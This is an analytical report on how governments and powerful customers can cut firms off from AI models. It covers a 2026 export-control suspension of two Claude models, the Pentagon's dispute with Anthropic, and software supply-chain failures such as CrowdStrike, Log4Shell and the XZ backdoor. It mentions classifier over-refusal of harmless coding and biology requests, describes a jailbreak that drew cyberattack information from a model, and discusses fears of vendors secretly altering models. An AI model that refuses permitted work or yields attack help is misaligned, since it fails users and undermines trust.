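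## How governments can withdraw a model from its users

A government can cut firms off from a model by giving an order to its vendor, even if the vendor wants to keep serving them. In June 2026 the US government did this to every user of two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its dispute was with Anthropic, so users could not end it by making concessions.

### The shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

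Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick's order did not bar American users. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Checking each account holder's nationality would not have been enough either, because a company's internal tools can pass on requests from foreign employees, and Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use could also fall under the order.

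Simon Willison, a software developer, had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01pm and could still use Fable 5. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The log in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, shows the first failure at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The error message contained an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. Customers who saw the announcement when Willison did had about an hour's notice that Friday evening.

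### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and obtained information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials the day before the order (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*).

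Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control when he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard about a national security threat. Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic says the White House never told it about this.

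Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same ones in later tests. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of an exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, even Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no vendor could release a new model.

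Anthropic ran these tests to defend itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. The government had still not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, when The Next Web published *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a tension between Anthropic's earlier description of models of this class as exceptionally dangerous and its later statement that the jailbreak offered nothing that other models lacked. Both can be true if the jailbreak reached only harmless capabilities. Anthropic says it did, and explains that its safeguards deliberately block many safe requests as a margin for error.

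### The legal basis

The letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June shows that two early accounts of the order were wrong. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka wrote in *The Off Switch* that Anthropic received only verbal notice, and Just Security guessed in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the government had used a power concerning weapons of mass destruction.

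It was an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, part of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China.
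- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The first provision fits the order badly because Lutnick restricted people from every foreign country, including allies. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

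It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This probably covers foreign Anthropic employees who handle the model's weights. But a customer only sends a prompt and receives an answer, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

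The government could reply that remote access makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. He finds the government's authority plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

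No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legal doubts like these give little protection to a firm that depends on a model, because Anthropic complied the same evening and even an urgent court order would probably have taken days.

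### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The clearance covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after more than 18 days offline. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

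Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to check requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user gets a notification. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some users soon complained of restricted coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

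Zheng (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model behind the classifier had not changed. But a firm that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days could no longer rely on the results, because an older model now handled some of the work.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing capacity for joint research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by withholding the licence. The government did have leverage, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

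### What customers lost

All other Claude models kept working, so a firm that ran all its tools on Opus and Haiku lost nothing. A firm with several vendors still lost any tool that ran only on Fable 5. In this case, depending on one version mattered more than depending on one vendor.

If the licence requirement had covered all of Anthropic's models, a firm would have needed a second vendor. If it had covered every American frontier model, a second American vendor would not have helped. The government has already influenced access to more than one vendor's models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI complied with the administration's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

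Buying the model through an intermediary did not help either. Vercel, which runs a gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all users and said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. This made it hard for a firm that needed 30 days to adapt an application to another model to decide whether to start. Waiting would have been the better choice, since Fable 5 came back before the work would have been finished, but nobody could have known that on 12 June.

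Legion, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, is the best-documented case of a firm that lost access. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. In its lawsuit, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said that it had lost the latest tool at the centre of its development, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company seeking an injunction has a strong incentive to describe its losses in such terms. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Fable 5 had been public for only three days. For that reason, Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged that the immediate impact on organisations was limited.

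Security teams may have lost more, because they were using Mythos for work that weaker models do less well. More than 100 executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating. None of these accounts gives a figure for the damage. The suspension shows how quickly a government can withdraw a model, but it is little guide to what would happen if a government withdrew one that firms had relied on for a year.

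### Sanctions and chips

Government sanctions can also lead a supplier to cut off a customer. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, which lost access to its email and to data held on Microsoft's systems. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. A firm that considers only its own government and its vendor's can therefore miss the risk of sanctions from a third.

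The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. The US sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court while a sanctioned official was being disconnected. It remains unclear who made the decision to disconnect the official. Later that year, the court reportedly decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

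A third method is to restrict the chips that models need. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Because the licence applies to the chips, regulators seem not to need to decide whether remote use is itself an export.

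The rule could affect firms outside China that use Chinese open-weight models. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, the lab behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A firm running downloaded Kimi weights would keep its current version but might wait longer for a better one.

### How other countries responded

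The Star's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision* (2026) reports that the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission also called the episode a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note calling for greater European digital autonomy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also warned against relying too heavily on American providers.

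European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder. Some wanted large joint investments in European AI. Such investments would take years to produce results, because Europe lacks large data centres and the power to run them. Other researchers thought that Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Britain has announced a £500 million fund for sovereign AI, but Mishcon de Reya says that no domestically available model can compete with Fable 5.

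Commercial contracts alone would not have prevented the June suspension. Most agreements with AI vendors let the vendor suspend a service to comply with the law, and a contract with Anthropic cannot bind the US government. An agreement between governments might have prevented the suspension if it had promised notice or exempted allies.

Asian firms faced similar risks. US officials had reportedly objected to supplying Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they considered too close to China, so even a customer in an allied country could come under suspicion because of its business ties. Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email, according to Reuters. Email is much easier to replace than a frontier model because many companies offer an equivalent service.

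### The case for such powers

Some of the harm a powerful model can do is irreversible. The vendor of a hosted model can switch it off, but can't take back an attack method a user has already obtained or answers a rival has already used for distillation. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, therefore argues that it is prudent to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

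How often a government would use this power depends on how it decides which models are dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two tests. Under the first, a government could restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are freely available. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. Hoefer thinks the second is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because waiting for proof that a capability is new could mean acting too late. The second test is also easier to apply, but it could cover almost every frontier model.

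Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Favouritism was already a concern because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Anthropic and the administration therefore disagreed less about whether the government should have this power than about the evidence and procedure for using it.

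An executive order of June 2026 sets out a voluntary alternative, in which vendors give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It may not be entirely voluntary, since Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. For customers, a review before release is still much better than a recall after it, because a delay makes them wait for a model they have not yet built anything on.

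## The Pentagon's reliance on Claude and its replacement

When the US government cut users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its own military was already trying to stop depending on Claude. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is about as powerful as a customer can be, because rival vendors want its business and it belongs to a government that can punish a supplier. If a vendor had leverage even over the Pentagon, ordinary firms would have more reason to worry.

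### How Claude entered classified systems

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One of these companies was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence data and helps officers choose targets.

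Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. A rival without a clearance would presumably have needed similar vetting before it could replace Claude, a delay most firms don't face when they switch models.

Anthropic had less control over these models than a vendor normally has over a hosted one. It delivered a version to the Pentagon or a contractor, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it before approving it. After that, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. This was like running an open-weight model, except that the Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy and only Anthropic could provide the next version.

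The policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services.

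Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon did not want a vendor to have a say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote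 that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

A military has good reason to avoid a tool that it needs permission to use in an emergency. But the limits on Claude's use were only contractual, so Claude would have kept running if an officer had breached them.

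### An ultimatum with two opposite threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" and made two threats:

- **Exclusion.** The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency.
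- **Compulsion.** The Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. If officials feared sabotage, forcing the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military would make little sense. The threats are more consistent if the Pentagon's problem was dependence, since a customer that relies on a supplier it can't control can either leave or take control. A customer with a good substitute ready would have had little reason to make the second threat.

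Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

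Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, under two different laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then sent a memo ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days. Lin's order dates the memo to 5 March, but the appeals court's opinion dates it to 6 March. Michael was still negotiating after the determinations, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

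According to Law&Crime, Anthropic argued in court that Hegseth had claimed urgency while ordering that Claude stay in use. The government could answer that a dangerous component may still take months to remove safely, but either way the Pentagon still needed the company it had just called a security risk.

### What agencies and contractors had to do

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That work is better done before a ban. These agencies may have depended on Claude less, but they may also have accepted more disruption than the military could.

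Hegseth's first order to contractors barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, though Hegseth never withdrew the order. The memo on removal covered only contractors' work for the Pentagon and required officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts.

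More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns. Defence contractors began to assess their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract moved to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. In a brief to Lin's court, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members would have to re-engineer their products for the government. They also complained that nobody had explained what to do about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

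On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, this meant contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts but could use it elsewhere. The same court upheld the designation in September. Lawyers at Blank Rome then advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them could be simpler than keeping Claude's work out of everything a firm sells to the military.

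A firm can therefore lose a model because an important customer objects to it, even if the vendor and regulators would let the firm keep using it. A contractor with a tested substitute could comply fairly cheaply, but one whose engineers worked only with Claude had to choose between an expensive migration and its defence business.

### Two rulings on two designations

Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations rested on different laws. This is why one court could strike down a designation in August and another could uphold one in September.

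| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's control | No access to deployed models; limits are contractual | Training shapes each new version |
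| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Acceptable, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither, and its lawyers pointed instead to the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

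That left a lack of trust, which Lin traced to Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She found that the Pentagon had raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public and had not properly considered milder measures. She also found that its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

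The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that its motive did not matter under the 2018 law. They also found it irrelevant that Anthropic had no kill switch, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

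The two courts considered different kinds of control. Anthropic could not suddenly take away a version the Pentagon already had, so it had almost none of the leverage a vendor gets from threatening an immediate cutoff. But it did control later versions, and a customer that refused a new one would fall further behind as other models improved, much as Cursor risked doing when OpenAI withheld its newest models.

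Training can also unintentionally hinder a customer. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This gives some support to the majority's concern, although a fault that a customer notices and reports is very different from secret sabotage.

A weakness in the majority's reasoning is that every vendor shapes its models through training, so replacing Claude does not remove the risk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the institute's brief in support of the government. The brief argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. That argument would apply equally to OpenAI, one of the replacements. OpenAI may have more technical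 control over the Pentagon's models than Anthropic had, because it supplies its models only through the cloud.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading seems more natural for a law about supply-chain security, and it takes better account of the leverage the ruling gives the government over other vendors.

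On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic remains in force.

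### How long the replacement took

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said Maven and the rest of Palantir's work had moved "months ago" and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was speaking 195 days after Trump's announcement, and the 180-day deadline had expired at the beginning of September. Lin's injunction may have made that deadline less binding, but it explicitly allowed the Pentagon to change vendors.

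If Michael's figures are right, moving everything took about seven months and moving Maven took less, in line with what most of IBM's executives expected for their core systems. Still, the Pentagon's timetable is only a rough guide to how long the work needed to take. Officials who have six months may use all six, and they might have moved faster in an emergency.

The accounts of how smoothly the migration went come mostly from people with a stake in it. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case for excluding it, so a smooth migration would vindicate him. Palantir's technology chief said there was no operational impact, but Palantir sells Maven and would want customers to believe it can change models easily. Weeks later, the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven. If they were right, there may have been no early disruption only because little had changed yet. This doesn't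 contradict Michael, since Maven could have moved off Claude later in the spring or summer.

Michael's 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. Teams often leave the hardest work until last, so the remaining tenth could have taken much more than a tenth of the effort. He also gave no cost. Even if operations continued without interruption, engineers had to test new models and adapt the software around them, and contractors had to do some of that work.

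There is even less evidence about quality. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. This may be true, but newer models from any vendor tend to be better than older ones, and the Pentagon presumably had little reason to install new versions of Claude while removing it.

One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which had no API access and did not let users build agents. Putting Claude on the same restricted platform would not have closed the gap, so the comparison does not measure the loss from the ban.

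The Pentagon also had advantages that a firm facing a sudden cutoff would lack. Claude kept working throughout, Anthropic had offered to help, and several rivals wanted the contract. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The case is good evidence that a rich and determined customer can make a planned switch in about half a year, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had stopped working on 27 February.

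Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". His main worry was that the chosen model might fall behind its rivals, because the leading model changes often. The Pentagon now uses several vendors but, like the firm with three vendors described earlier, it could still depend on one of them for a particular task.

### Who had leverage over whom

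The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude and Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions, so the company lost the customer and the Pentagon lost the model. Anthropic refused even though it feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had a large commercial business to fall back on. Amodei's position was also that removing the limits would defeat the company's founding purpose, and a threat works less well on a vendor that cares about something other than revenue.

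Anthropic never seems to have used the Pentagon's dependence as a threat. By offering to help the Pentagon switch, it gave up most of the bargaining power that the six-month transition might have provided. A more aggressive vendor could have demanded more in return for its cooperation. Trump's threat of prosecution would have made that dangerous, but few private customers could protect themselves with such a threat.

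The government still wanted Anthropic's newest work. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with White House officials, and news reports indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Other vendors could take over Claude's existing work, but in April the government apparently saw something in Mythos that it could not get elsewhere.

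## What failures of shared software components show

Most firms shared an operating system long before they shared an AI model, and security specialists argued for years about whether that was dangerous. Detailed public reports explain how several failures of shared software spread and what stopped them.

### The argument over Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance put everyone's security at risk. Most of the world's computers ran Windows and shared its flaws, so a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) that could get into one could get into most of the others. They also thought that Microsoft tied its products together to keep customers from leaving, which made the software more complex and so more prone to flaws. They recommended that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or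 critical industry. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's rivals published the report.

Few customers diversified. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that businesses expected diversity to cost more than it returned. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, said then that the risk had grown, but he later saw flaws in the argument. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) points out that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by less expert staff, and that two systems provide very little diversity.

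The US Air Force faced the same choice in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, held a workshop on the plan. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack.

| Attack | What it exploits | If all machines are identical | If machines differ |
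|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a machine | Experts can get one setup right | Some machine probably has a mistake |
| Technology | A flaw in the software | One attack works everywhere | One attack works on some machines |
| Trust | Machines that trust others on their network | The attacker has one kind of machine to break into | The attacker can break into the weakest kind and move on from there |

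The workshop's experts had no data on how common each kind of attack was, but they believed that configuration attacks were the most common, so the report advised the Air Force to go ahead.

The report recommended automated diversity as a defence against technology attacks. A tool makes random changes to each copy of a program without altering what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, varied where it kept things in memory, so an attack that depends on an exact location usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Automated diversity is much cheaper than N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, but it doesn't always work, and a crash can be serious on a system that has to stay up. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

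Statistics have not settled the argument, partly because there is no agreed way to measure a monoculture, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* points out. The best evidence comes from individual incidents.

### CrowdStrike: one update for every machine

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million computers. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines.

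CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, when Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had existed since February but caused no trouble at first, because the tests and all earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read a value for it. A new rule on 19 July required that value, and Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

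CrowdStrike sent updates in two ways. It released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent detection rules to all customers without a staged rollout, because they were meant for responding quickly to new threats. The fault was in a rules update, so customers who had chosen to run an older version of the program were still exposed if that version dated from February or later, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows.

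CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that were offline during that time were not affected, nor were Macs and Linux machines. But withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' machines) to be back online.

Using a second supplier's security product on some machines would have limited the damage to a firm. A hospital that had split each ward's computers between two products, for example, could have kept using the ones that ran the unaffected product. Installing both products on every computer would have made a crash more likely, since either one could crash the machine.

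CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group, then to larger and larger groups. It waits at each stage and rolls the rules back if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules.

### Log4Shell: a component firms did not know they had

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature for looking up data, which turned out to let an attacker run code on a server by getting it to log a particular piece of text. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw, later called Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021. Someone else made it public before a fix was generally available, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US investigation.

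The flaw had spread over eight years, as developers built Log4j into their software and others built that software into their own. Google (2021) first counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main repository of Java software. It later reduced the count to just over 17,000, about 4% of the repository, when it became clear that only one part of Log4j contained the flaw. About 7,000 of the packages in the first count used Log4j directly. Most of the others depended on it several levels down, often five, and developers had to update each level before the one above it.

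Nobody had a list of Log4j's users. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, about 16 years of work for one person. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. Many others had to wait for their vendors to tell them.

Firms that could not upgrade at once could block servers from making outbound connections, delete the file that contained the flawed feature, or disconnect the servers. The board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though nobody had reliable figures. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or more.

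Buying from a second supplier would not reliably have helped, because two competing products could both contain Log4j, just as AI tools from two companies can both run on Claude.

### XZ and SolarWinds: a compromised supplier

In early 2024 a backdoor appeared in XZ, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins on a test system took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes how it worked.

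Most of the malicious code was in files disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code, where a reviewer would be more likely to look. The program that handles remote logins uses XZ only indirectly. Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, which starts and manages services, and systemd's library uses XZ. This let the backdoor replace a function that checks login keys, and Freund thought it probably gave an attacker access without a valid login. He suspected that the developer who had added the files was directly involved.

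Slow adoption limited the damage. Few distributions had taken up the two bad versions, and those that had mostly used them in pre-release systems. Luck helped too. Freund says he is not a security researcher, and the backdoor stayed inactive under some of the tools an investigator would use.

Buying Linux from two suppliers would not have provided much protection, because both could have built their systems from the same XZ release.

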